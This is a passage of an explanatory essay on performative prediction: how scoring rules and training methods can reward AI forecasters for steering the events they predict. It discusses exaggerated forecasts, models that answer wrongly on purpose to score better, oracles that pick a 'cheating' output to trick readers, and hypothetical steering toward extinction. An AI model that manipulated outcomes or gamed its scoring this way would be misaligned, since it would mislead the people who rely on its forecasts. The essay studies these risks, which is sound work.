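Raising the announced chance of a run from 90% to 100% adds 0.0029 to the forecaster's expected penalty because the announcement no longer matches the true chance, but subtracts 0.0389 because the run has become easier to predict. Exaggeration also helps at the low end, where announcing 3% scores better than announcing an honest 10%. Announcing a certain run scores best overall only because of how these particular depositors react. Under the logarithmic score, the best announcement is slightly lower, at about 97%, because that score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone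 who calls an event certain and turns out wrong. Announcing 97% makes the chance of a run about 94%.

### Why honesty almost never scores best

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the bank is not an isolated case. In their setting, somebody wants forecasts from an expert, who may be a person or an AI. Only the expert knows the response function. The expert reports whatever has the highest expected score, taking into account the report's own effect. They call such a report performatively optimal.

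Let G(p) be the average score of an honest report when the event's probability is p. For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − 2p + 2p². It is lowest, at 0.5, for a coin toss, and rises to 1 for events that are certain to happen or certain not to. Every strictly proper scoring rule (a proper rule under which no other report can tie with the honest one) has a G that curves upwards in this way. If the expert raises the announcement p slightly, the score changes at the rate

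G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + G′(p) × f′(p).

The first term rewards honest reporting and is zero at a fixed point. The second term, the reward for steering, is the rate at which the honest score rises with the event's probability, multiplied by the rate at which that probability rises with the announcement. At the honest forecast of 0.9 for the bank, the second term is 1.6 × 0.64, or about 1.02. Raising the announcement by one percentage point therefore raises the score by about 0.01, so an expert who wants the best score will not announce 0.9.

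A fixed point between 0 and 1 can score best only if the second term is also zero there. This requires either that a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event at that point, or that the fixed point is at the minimum of G, which is 50% for the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the probability of either case is zero for a smooth response function drawn at random. They therefore conclude that the best report is almost never a fixed point. The theorem alone doesn't show that the best report is far from one.

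Rewarding accuracy can reward steering even when only one forecast is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasting a run with probability p makes its actual chance 0.06 + 0.9p. The only correct forecast is 60%, and it scores 0.52. Announcing 100% makes the chance 96% and scores 0.92. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same construction to prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can score an incorrect forecast above the correct one. They start from a world where every forecast makes itself correct, so more extreme forecasts score better, and then weaken the forecast's influence very slightly. The extreme forecast is no longer correct, but it still scores better than the correct one.

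### How large the error can be

The same formula limits how wrong the best report can be. For the quadratic score, setting the rate of change to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5).

Since p is at most half a unit away from 0.5, the error can't exceed half the slope of the response function. If the slope is 0.2, announcing an extra 10 points raises the event's probability by 2 points, and the error is at most 10 percentage points. The error reaches that limit if, for example, the only correct forecast is 87.5%. The best-scoring report is then 100%, and the event happens 90% of the time. The logarithmic score has a smaller maximum error at the same slope, about 4.5 points.

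In that example, the report can be 12.5 points from the correct public forecast, though it is only 10 points from the probability it produces. As the slope approaches 1, the limit on the report's distance from the correct public forecast grows until it no longer rules out any report. The worry is therefore greatest where people react strongly to forecasts, and it doesn't arise for events that forecasts can't affect, such as the path of a comet.

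A better scoring rule might help. The general form of the equation has G′(p)/G″(p) where the quadratic rule has p − 0.5, so a designer can shrink the error by choosing a G whose slope is small compared with its curvature. For an exponential function, this ratio is the same everywhere, and the designer can make it as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential functions to prove that, when there are two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, for any chosen level of error some proper scoring rule brings the error below it.

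However, these rules make the stakes very uneven. To keep errors below one percentage point when the slope may be as high as 1, the penalty for a small misreport near 67% has to be about 17 million times the penalty for the same misreport near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and they expect an AI trained with one to predict badly wherever the stakes are low. These rules also leave the expert with a reason to favour one correct forecast over another. With an exponential that rises with p, the expert would announce something close to 0.9 for the bank rather than 0.1. With the mirror-image rule, the expert would favour 0.1, but the designer would need to know in advance which end of the range was harmful.

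With three or more outcomes, even this solution fails. G can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is a forecast. Honest forecasts on the same contour line earn equal scores. Any such landscape has a nearly straight stretch of contour, and an expert who misreports by a small step along it loses very little. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which each step along the contour pushes the true probabilities uphill, so the expert gains more than the misreport loses. Therefore, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. However, the minimum error their proof establishes is only about 1.3% of the strength of the influence when that influence is weak, so a rule that is good enough for practical use might still exist.

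Their simulations give a better idea of typical errors under the quadratic rule. They drew 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts over five outcomes and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes. They measured error as the distance between the announced probabilities and the resulting ones. The average error was 0.10, which could mean a forecast 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another. Half of the errors were above 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138.

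The random worlds in these simulations responded strongly to forecasts. The trend line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted implies that, on average, a change in the forecast could shift the outcome by up to 56% of that change. Few public forecasts can influence events that strongly in general, though some may near a tipping point. If the outcome shifted by only 5% of the change in the forecast, the best report on a two-outcome event would be wrong by at most 2.5 percentage points.

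### Forecasts that decide what people do

Forecasts have far more influence when somebody uses them to choose between actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which can be put in terms of a manager choosing between two projects. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. The manager asks an expert about both, picks the one with the higher forecast, and pays the expert by the logarithmic score on that project alone.

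If the expert is honest, the manager picks the first project, and the expert's average score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If the expert instead reports a 20% chance for the first project and is honest about the second, the manager picks the second, and the average score is 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or −0.56. The expert scores better because the outcome of a project that will probably fail is easier to predict than a coin toss. The manager's chance of success has halved, from 50% to 25%, and the manager will probably never find out, since nobody tries the first project and the forecast for the second was accurate.

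In this example, the true odds for each project don't depend on the expert's report, so correct forecasts exist, but standard scoring still fails to elicit them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove a more general impossibility result of this kind in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

Hudson mentions an extreme version of the worry, in which a powerful predictor steers towards human extinction because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The mathematics supports the claim that rewarding accuracy pushes a predictor in that direction, but it doesn't show that a real predictor would have enough influence to cause extinction, or that its training would ever reward it for doing so.

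### Does training on past data avoid the problem?

One reply is that developers train forecasters on events that are already over, and no forecast can change those. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way, using 7,076 questions drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a named candidate would win Portugal's presidential runoff. For each question, the model received only information from before a cutoff date and produced eight forecasts. The training then made the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight more likely. With each of five proper scoring rules, the model became more accurate on 965 questions it hadn't trained on.

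The outcome was the same for all eight forecasts, so nothing rewarded the model for influencing that outcome. This reply is good but limited, so the bank calculation doesn't describe how these researchers train their forecaster.

But the protection comes from the data, not the algorithm. Oesterheld and colleagues compare what different algorithms would do if a developer trained on live forecasts. Ordinary gradient descent takes the observed outcome as given and adjusts the forecast to fit it better. This leaves only the pull towards honesty, the first term in the formula for the rate of change. A policy-gradient method instead tries various forecasts and makes the ones that earned higher scores more likely. If each forecast has affected its own outcome, this brings back the second term, the reward for steering. The same happens with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each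 possible action and picks the best.

Turtel and colleagues use a method from the policy-gradient family. The method is harmless on questions that have already been resolved. If a company instead published forecasts and scored each one against the outcome that followed, the same scoring rule could reward steering.

Hudson lists four ways steering might arise even if no developer deliberately trains for it. A model could come to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Some form of selection other than gradient descent, including competition between companies, could favour forecasters that steer. Developers might build powerful models without using gradients. Or a model trained only on history might generalize badly once it is deployed and knows that its forecasts have effects.

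The last of these is hard to rule out from training results, because on past data a model that reports the most likely outcome gives the same answers as one that reports whatever will score best. The answers differ only when forecasts can affect the outcomes. The matching answers aren't evidence that models learn the second rule, and the first seems simpler.

Choosing forecasters by their accuracy can reward steering even when the forecaster has no motive to steer. In an experiment with human participants from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over five rounds because participants changed their behaviour, while the AI's prediction policy stayed fixed. A customer who chose forecasters by their track records would count this increase as skill.

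### Selection brings the incentive out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested selection directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later face. They call an incentive to cause this shift hidden if a learner doesn't act on it even with ample training, and they asked which training methods lead learners to act on it.

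In the first test, a forecasting problem, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next round, so a deliberately bad forecast now makes a later one easy.

The second test adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that the learner played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earned the learner a full point more in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so they intended it to defect every time. A learner that kept cooperating was instead giving up current reward to increase its future reward.

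Plain gradient-based learners passed both tests, almost never showing the unwanted behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best-scoring 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the reward was the same. A developer would be doing something similar by keeping whichever saved copy of the newspaper's AI has the best record. Learners that happen to make their own future easier score well and get copied, so no learner has to look ahead.

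Frequent replacement made failure more likely. Failure also occurred when replacement followed every round, too soon for a long planning horizon to be the explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards.

Experiments with Q-learning supported this. Even with no population and no selection, the learner failed in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last move, it usually cooperated after cooperating, which pays 0, and defected after defecting, which pays −0.5. Averaging those rewards made cooperation look about as good as defection, even though defection pays more in any single round. So a system told to ignore the future can still behave in ways that exploit it.

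In the third setup, a simulated news site, a small neural network predicted what each visitor would click and chose the top article accordingly. Seeing an article raised a visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors who disliked what they saw came back less often, so the audience changed under any recommender. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner than with plain training, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically ended up as a single type of user, which is easy to predict. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy; at lower accuracy, population-based training caused less change than plain training.

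Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, in which they rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner did to make the future easier benefited the next learner to arrive. This didn't work on the news site. In the first two tests, it brought the unwanted behaviour close to the plain learners' level, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and a swap after every round.

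The experiments used tiny learners, the first with only two adjustable numbers, in worlds built to make steering easy to discover. The same scoring rule gave opposite results under different training methods, which is good evidence that the rule alone doesn't determine whether a system steers. But the experiments are little help in estimating how often a large model would discover a way to influence real readers, because the effects of a real forecast are slow, noisy and hard to separate from other events.

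### The nearest tests on language models

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether a language model rewarded for accurate forecasts learns to steer events in the outside world. The closest experiments involve a smaller kind of influence. A model answers a question and states how confident it is, so it can change its answer to make its own correctness easier to predict.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence in either case. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model states c honestly, the average reward is c − c(1 − c), or c². An answer that is more likely to be right therefore earns more on average, and the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer on purpose. On a set of questions that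 require combining several facts, the model was about as accurate as one rewarded for correctness alone (62.1% against 63.0%), and its average calibration error was much lower (0.03 against 0.37).

The logarithmic score removes that safeguard. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns 0. The model therefore does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose unless its best guess is more than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues point out this flaw, which arises because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and show that proper scoring rules with bounded scores can avoid it.

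*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes something similar in practice, under one reward based on squared error. By the end of training, a small model with three billion parameters had stopped offering educated guesses on some questions. On one question, it gave up in six out of eight responses. The evidence is three hand-picked questions, which the paper presents as representative.

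Both cases depend on the model choosing its answer as well as its confidence. The method in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) scores only the confidence a model expresses in an answer it has already given, so the model can't improve that score by changing the answer.

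## The case that feedback can steer without any incentive

A forecaster can also move outcomes a long way when nothing rewards it for doing so, if people react to its forecasts and its developers keep retraining it on the results. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) describes a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions most prominently. Suppose visitors would watch a certain video for 10 minutes on average without a prediction, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing because the video gets a better place on the page. A prediction of x minutes then leads to average viewing of 10 + 0.5x minutes.

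The first model learns from old data and predicts 10 minutes, so viewing rises to 15. Engineers retrain the model on the new data. It now predicts 15, and viewing rises to 17.5. The next predictions are 17.5 and 18.75, and later ones approach 20. At 20 the prediction is correct and further retraining changes nothing. Viewing has doubled, although the engineers only kept the model fitted to the latest data.

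If each predicted minute added 0.9 minutes of viewing, the same routine would end at a prediction of 100 minutes. In general, the final prediction is the undisturbed level divided by (1 − b), where b is the strength of the feedback.

| Extra viewing per predicted minute | Final prediction, in minutes | Retrainings needed to come within 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 43 |
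| 0.99 | 1,000 | 458 |

Large drifts therefore take many rounds. When b is exactly 1, every retraining adds 10 minutes and no prediction is ever correct. When b is above 1, each step is bigger than the last, and only an outside limit, such as the length of the video, can stop the drift.

### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out general conditions under which retraining settles on a stable model. They write θ for a model's adjustable numbers. The video example has only one, the predicted number of minutes. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that people produce once the model with those numbers is in use. For the video, D(θ) is a spread of viewing times averaging 10 + 0.5θ minutes.

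The distribution map extends the response function from single forecasts to whole models. It also covers changes in the people a model describes, as when loan applicants change their payment patterns to get a better credit score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several feedback loops by whether a decision based on the model changes a person's characteristics, the outcome or the data available for later training.

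A loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that it would itself bring about. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining also compares models on the data that the current one produces, so it leaves a stable model unchanged.

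Whether retraining gets there depends on three constants.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the video, with squared error as the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ε, the sensitivity | The most the data can shift when θ changes by one unit | 0.5 |
| β, the smoothness | The most the slope of the loss can change when a data point or θ moves by one unit | 2 |
| γ, the strong convexity | The least sharply the loss curves upwards as θ moves away from the best fit | 2 |

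Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift in the data by the earth mover's distance. If each set of data is a pile of earth, this is the average distance that someone would have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. Their main theorem states that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

For the video, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

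The proof follows a change in the model through one round. If θ moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, this moves the best fit by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most that ratio. The video's predictions start 10 minutes short of the stable point, then are 5 minutes short, then 2.5, which matches a ratio of 0.5.

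Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never settle if any one of these conditions fails. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, much as in the school-closure case, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Weak influence on the data doesn't guarantee convergence by itself either. In another example, the loss is a sloping straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end of the permitted range. A slight change in the data can reverse the slope and send the model to the opposite end, which happens in this example after every retraining, however little the model affects the data.

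In practice, developers retrain on samples and often adjust a model a little at a time. Perdomo and colleagues prove similar results for both cases, with stricter limits on ε. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) adds that uncertainty from one round of data passes into the next. It applies the framework to self-evolving language-model systems, whose use shapes the data they later learn from. It also notes that, under suitable conditions, retraining can approach the stable point without anyone modelling how the data respond, so the video platform's engineers would not need to know that a prediction affects viewing.

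### A stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast, which retraining leaves unchanged, can differ from the optimal one, which has the lowest average error. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, announcing a probability p of heads makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2p. Retraining settles on 75%, which is correct when announced. Announcing 83.3% gives the lowest average squared error, although the true probability is then only 76.7%. Rewarding a forecaster for low squared error therefore pushes it past the accurate forecast that retraining reaches, by the same mechanism as in the bank run.

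Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L can be so large that this limit rules nothing out, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that stable models do nearly as well as possible when their influence is weak.

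In their construction, the model is a single number θ, and deploying it makes every data point equal εθ. Take ε = 0.75, let θ range from −10 to 10, and let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, where z is the data point. If the developer starts with θ = 10, the data are all 7.5 and the loss is −25, the lowest any model can achieve after deployment. But on those data a model with θ = 7.5 would have a loss of −28.1, so retraining switches to it. Once people respond to the new model, the data move to 5.625 and the loss rises to −14.1, up from −25. Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data but raises the loss after deployment. The model converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest possible after deployment.

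This happens in their construction whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. In that range, the convergence theorem guarantees that retraining will reach the stable point. Widening the range of θ can make the gap between the best and worst models arbitrarily large. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether those ideas are reasonable elsewhere.

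Their loss is artificial, though, and doesn't measure forecasting error. In the video example, where viewing varies randomly by the same amount whatever the prediction, the stable prediction of 20 minutes is also the most accurate. Their result shows that convergence is no evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that retraining usually ends badly.

Perdomo gives an example that does use forecasting error. An event becomes one percentage point more likely than announced if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely than announced if the forecast is higher. Suppose the first forecast is 0%. The event then has a 1% chance, so the retrained forecast is 1%, and the next is 2%. After 50 retrainings, the forecast is 50%, and from then on it alternates between 50% and 51%. Retraining has raised the event's probability from 1% to about 50%, and the average squared error from 0.01 to about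 0.25.

As in the outbreak example, no single number is correct here, but mixing 50% with a figure very slightly above it very nearly passes Perdomo's tests. That mixture also has nearly the worst possible squared error. Perdomo concludes that good prediction sometimes requires steering, since announcing 0% or 100% would make the event far more predictable. Those two announcements score equally well on his measure, even though, if the event is an epidemic, announcing 0% is much better than the coin toss and announcing 100% is much worse.

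### Consistent forecasts are easy to find

Developers are far more likely to end up with a stable model than an optimal one. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that an iterative procedure can usually find a stable model quickly if the data respond smoothly to changes in the model. Developers can also check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data its deployment produces and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to know how people would react to every other model as well.

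Perdomo's results go further, since they don't require a smooth response. One method he uses, a 2005 algorithm called K29, keeps a record of its past forecasts and how far the outcomes differed from them. For each number it might announce next, it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. A positive total means that outcomes in such situations have tended to be higher than forecast. The algorithm announces 100% if the total is still positive there, 0% if the total is already negative there, and otherwise looks for a number where the total is zero by repeatedly halving the range. The finished forecaster makes each forecast using a rule picked at random from those used along the way.

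The remaining error under each chosen test shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Perdomo notes that this is as fast as ordinary learning from data that forecasts can't affect. K29 contains no estimate of how readers will react and never compares one outcome with another. A developer who looked inside it would find no plan to influence people, or even a representation of them, but its forecasts would still influence readers.

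### Four oracles in one simulation

Armstrong put several ways of learning side by side in a simulation. On each turn an oracle outputs a number x between −5 and 5. The world then produces a number y at random, and the oracle's loss is (x − y)². The average of y depends on the oracle's answer:

- 2x + 2 when x is at most −1
- x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 when x is at least 1

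These formulas have two fixed points, −2 and 4. Small errors grow around −2, where the slope is 2, and shrink around 4, where it is about −0.83. The standard deviation of y also depends on x. It is 0 when x is below −2.5, 1 from there up to x = 1, and equal to x above that. A correct answer of −2 therefore has an average loss of 1, and a correct answer of 4 has an average loss of 16. An answer of −2.5 has a loss of 0.25, because y is then almost exactly −3 every time.

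Armstrong added one exception, a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero. This region represents a "cheating" output that hacks the set-up or tricks the person reading it. Each run lasted 10,000 turns.

| Oracle | How it chose its answers | Where it ended | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | The average of every y so far | 4 in 69.3% of 1,000 runs, −5 in the rest | 16 at 4, and 9 at −5 |
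| Few possible answers | The best-scoring of 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of 1,000 runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| Many possible answers | The best-scoring of 101 numbers, a tenth apart | 2.5, the cheating output | 0 |
| Counterfactual | The average of y on turns when nobody saw its answer | 1 | 0, leaving out random variation |

The oracle that did not account for its influence began with a random answer and then reported the average of what it had seen. Whether it drifted up or down depended mainly on which side of −2 it started. About 30% of the permitted range lies below −2, which fits the 30.7% of runs that got stuck at the lower limit. Without that limit, the answers in those runs would have kept falling forever. In both groups of runs, the oracle's loss was lower while it was learning than after it had settled.

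The oracle with few possible answers spent 1,000 turns trying all eleven whole numbers, then kept repeating the one with the lowest average loss. In nearly half the runs it chose −3, although y is then −4 and the answer is always wrong by 1. That steady error gives the same average loss as the random variation around the correct answer of −2. The oracle never gave the cheating answer, 2.5, because it was not on the list. When the list had 101 numbers, including 2.5, the oracle settled on 2.5 for the rest of the run.

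For the counterfactual oracle, the program erased the answer on one turn in ten and treated it as 0. The oracle learned only from those turns. When the answer is 0, y averages 1, so the oracle's estimate quickly reached 1. The cheating output gained it nothing, since an erased answer can't trick anybody. But the oracle's answer is accurate on average only if nobody reads it. If people read an answer of 1, y averages 2.

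With the erased case as the undisturbed level, the oracle that only averaged its data moved the outcome from 1 to 4 in most runs and to −8 in the others. It could not compare the scores of different answers, and it ended with higher losses than the oracles that could. Armstrong designed the curve to show many behaviours at once, so the percentages don't measure how often real forecasters would drift. The simulation does show that removing the incentive to steer can leave an oracle both less accurate and further from where it began.

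### Learning from corrections and learning from rewards

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski draws a distinction that explains these results. Some systems learn from corrections. After each answer they find out what they should have said, and training moves them towards it. Others learn from rewards, so they find out only how good their answer was. If a forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain and it rains, a correction moves the next forecast up. With a reward, the forecaster learns only the score that 40% earned, and it has to try other answers to find out whether they score higher. When answers affect outcomes, trying them also reveals which ones make the world easier to predict.

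Armstrong's averaging oracle and the retrained model on the video platform learn from corrections, while the oracles that tried out lists of numbers learn from rewards.

Demski was building on Wei Dai's argument, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), that supervised training eliminates self-confirming predictions. In supervised training, developers compare a system's outputs with labels that give the right answers. Dai's argument requires that each output stay sealed until an automated process has compared it with its label, so that the output can't affect how anybody produces the label. The video platform doesn't meet this condition because its labels are viewing times, which visitors produce after the prediction has moved the video up the page. Supervised training takes away the reward for steering, but the feedback remains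 unless the labels are also independent of the system's outputs.

Dai later retreated from part of the claim. A supervised system doesn't explore, so it can't stumble on an answer that corrupts its own scoring. But training might still produce a model with its own goal of minimizing its loss, and such a model could try to change the labels. Dai suggested that developers would need a model that minimizes its loss while behaving as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai thought this would be an unnatural kind of system for training to produce.

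Demski argues that most learning algorithms don't search for fixed points and often fail to reach one. They may cycle or wander indefinitely. This differs from how some people who worry about self-fulfilling forecasts picture a predictor, as surveying all the fixed points and selecting one. Fashion sometimes settles at a fixed point and sometimes doesn't. The expectation that businessmen would wear ties kept them wearing ties for a long time, while other trends lose their appeal as soon as everybody expects them. Logical induction is an exception among algorithms because it searches for fixed points and can choose among them, but its search is exhaustive and takes an enormous amount of computation.

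Demski also warns against thinking of training on live data as steady improvement of the model. A small enough adjustment improves the fit to a fixed dataset on average, but with live data, each adjustment relies on future data resembling current data. If the adjustment itself changes the future data, it may make the fit worse.

The size of the adjustments can determine whether such a learner settles on a forecast. Suppose growers react so strongly that a wheat forecast of p dollars leads to a price of 8 − 1.5p. The only correct forecast is then 3.20 dollars. An economist who starts at 3 dollars and always announces the last price will announce 3.50, 2.75 and then about 3.88, moving further from 3.20 each time. If the economist instead moves only a tenth of the way towards the last price each time, the next forecasts are 3.05 and about 3.09, and they keep rising towards 3.20.

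Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove a version of this for probability forecasts under a proper scoring rule. A stop-gradient is a programming instruction that lets a number through a calculation but blocks any training signal from passing back. As in ordinary gradient descent, a stop-gradient on the outcome leaves only the pull towards honesty, so training can settle only where the forecast is correct. If the steps are small and the slope of f at a fixed point is below 1, forecasts that start near that point converge to it.

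Their result qualifies Demski's point but doesn't refute it. Learning from corrections may never converge, but if it does, it converges to a correct forecast. Treutlein and Hudson add that nothing in the learner or its training selects for one fixed point over another, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the details of the method.

Developers can accidentally lose this property if they try several learning algorithms and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Such selection can reward steering, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested.

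### How far drift could go

In the bank example, correcting the forecast daily from a start of 50% ends with a calm bank, whereas an AI that maximizes its expected score announces that a run is certain. Drift follows people's reactions and can settle only on an accurate forecast. Steering aimed at a better score can pass over an accurate forecast for a false one that scores higher. It can also find an isolated answer like the cheating output, which none of the averaging oracle's 1,000 runs ended on.

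Drift is also easier to reverse, because nothing in the system works to restore it. If an editor sees the figure climbing from 70% and prints 50% instead, the daily corrections will bring it the rest of the way down. An AI that maximizes its score would return to 100% at the next opportunity.

Engineers may be able to measure drift early. Hardt shows that three successive predictions are enough in simple cases. For the video, they are 10, 15 and 17.5. The second increase is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. The undisturbed level is then 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the predictions will level off at 20. This works only if people keep reacting in the same way and nothing else changes viewing in the meantime.

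Hardt is fairly optimistic about where retraining leads. He proves that if developers add a penalty for large predictions, retraining can recover a "stable signal", the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's influence is much stronger. In the video example with feedback of 0.9, a penalty equal to the square of the prediction lowers the final prediction from 100 minutes to 9.1, and actual viewing from 100 to 18.2. Even with feedback of 2, where predictions would grow without limit under ordinary retraining, a penalty four times as large holds viewing at 16.7. The penalty makes the predictions less accurate, since they are only half of actual viewing in the first case and a fifth in the second.

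Retraining recovers the proportions between cases only if the feedback is equally strong for all of them, and it doesn't recover their levels. If every video has the same feedback strength, the better videos keep their lead, but people may still watch all of them ten times as long as they otherwise would. If the strength varies, a worse video can overtake a better one. A video that people would otherwise watch for 10 minutes ends at 20 with feedback of 0.5, while one that they would otherwise watch for 8 minutes ends at 40 with feedback of 0.8.

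This mathematics doesn't limit the harm that drift can do, because performative risk measures the model's loss, not the damage to anyone else. For example, an AI might forecast how many divisions a country's rival will station at their shared border. If the two sides' reactions to each other added 0.9 of a division to the rival's force for each division predicted, retraining would take the forecast from 10 divisions to 100. The final forecast would be accurate, but neither government would have wanted the build-up.

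So drift could be catastrophic in principle, but only if people's reactions already lead towards a catastrophe, the feedback stays strong far from the starting point, and nobody intervenes for dozens of rounds. With feedback of 0.2, for example, drift adds only a quarter to the undisturbed level. A system that aims at an outcome can search for the rare answer that brings it about, so it depends less on the situation already being dangerous.

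Drift is more dangerous in real cases than these examples suggest, for two reasons. The first is that some outcomes are permanent. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic framework has no memory and assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. But a failed bank doesn't reopen when the forecast improves, so a process that would eventually settle somewhere harmless can do lasting damage first.

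A capable predictor may also not need the rounds. Treutlein and Hudson describe a model that learned from historical data to report what it believes, and that also understands how its reports affect people. Before answering, it might adjust its report to allow for this effect, and keep adjusting until the report matches what it expects to happen once people see it. The video platform's first published prediction would then be 20 minutes, or 100 with stronger feedback, and the engineers would not see a series of rising figures that could alert them.

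Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracles would predict only what they can't influence. Among oracles that can influence what they predict, they prefer those that settle on a fixed point without choosing which one. They expect such an oracle to be safer if its only fixed point is safe, or if a randomly chosen one probably is. The bank example has three fixed points. If the starting figure were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, repeated correction would have a 40% chance of ending at a fixed point where a run is probable.

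## The case that a plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out

Retraining seldom leads a forecaster to a rare answer, because each new forecast stays close to what people have just done. But people deliberately ask a plan-writing oracle for rare answers. A bank's president wants a way nobody at the bank has thought of to stop the run, and a doctor wants a cure that other doctors have missed. Since at least 2008, AI safety researchers have argued over whether such a system is safe if a person reads each plan and decides whether to use it.

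### An AI that only displays options

Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known case for systems that only predict or propose plans while explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute was a research group that wanted to build a powerful AI with goals close enough to human ones for it to act safely by itself. Karnofsky thought the group had overlooked a safer design.

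Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Misleading the driver would serve no purpose, because the software isn't built to get anyone to take a particular road. Karnofsky called a system like this a tool, and a system that acts on its own calculations an agent.

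A tool and an agent can share most of their code. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a dataset. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with the intermediate results it predicts and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep the calculation separate from what follows, as they do in nearly all existing software, and never write the instruction to act.

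Suppose the bank's president asks a tool AI how to stop the run. It lists twenty options. The president crosses out one that relies on false accounts, tries a cheap one at a single branch, and asks again after seeing the result. This trial and error is the strongest part of the proposal. Karnofsky believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from releasing an all-powerful autonomous AI above 90%, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the argument that its goals were safe. If a tool scores a plan badly, it makes a bad suggestion, which somebody can still reject.

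Karnofsky also answered some likely objections. He argued that a tool wouldn't need to gather data itself, because it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next. It could help design a better version of itself for a set number of rounds and then stop. He expected people to use it, among other things, to work out how to build a safe agent.

### Danger in the search

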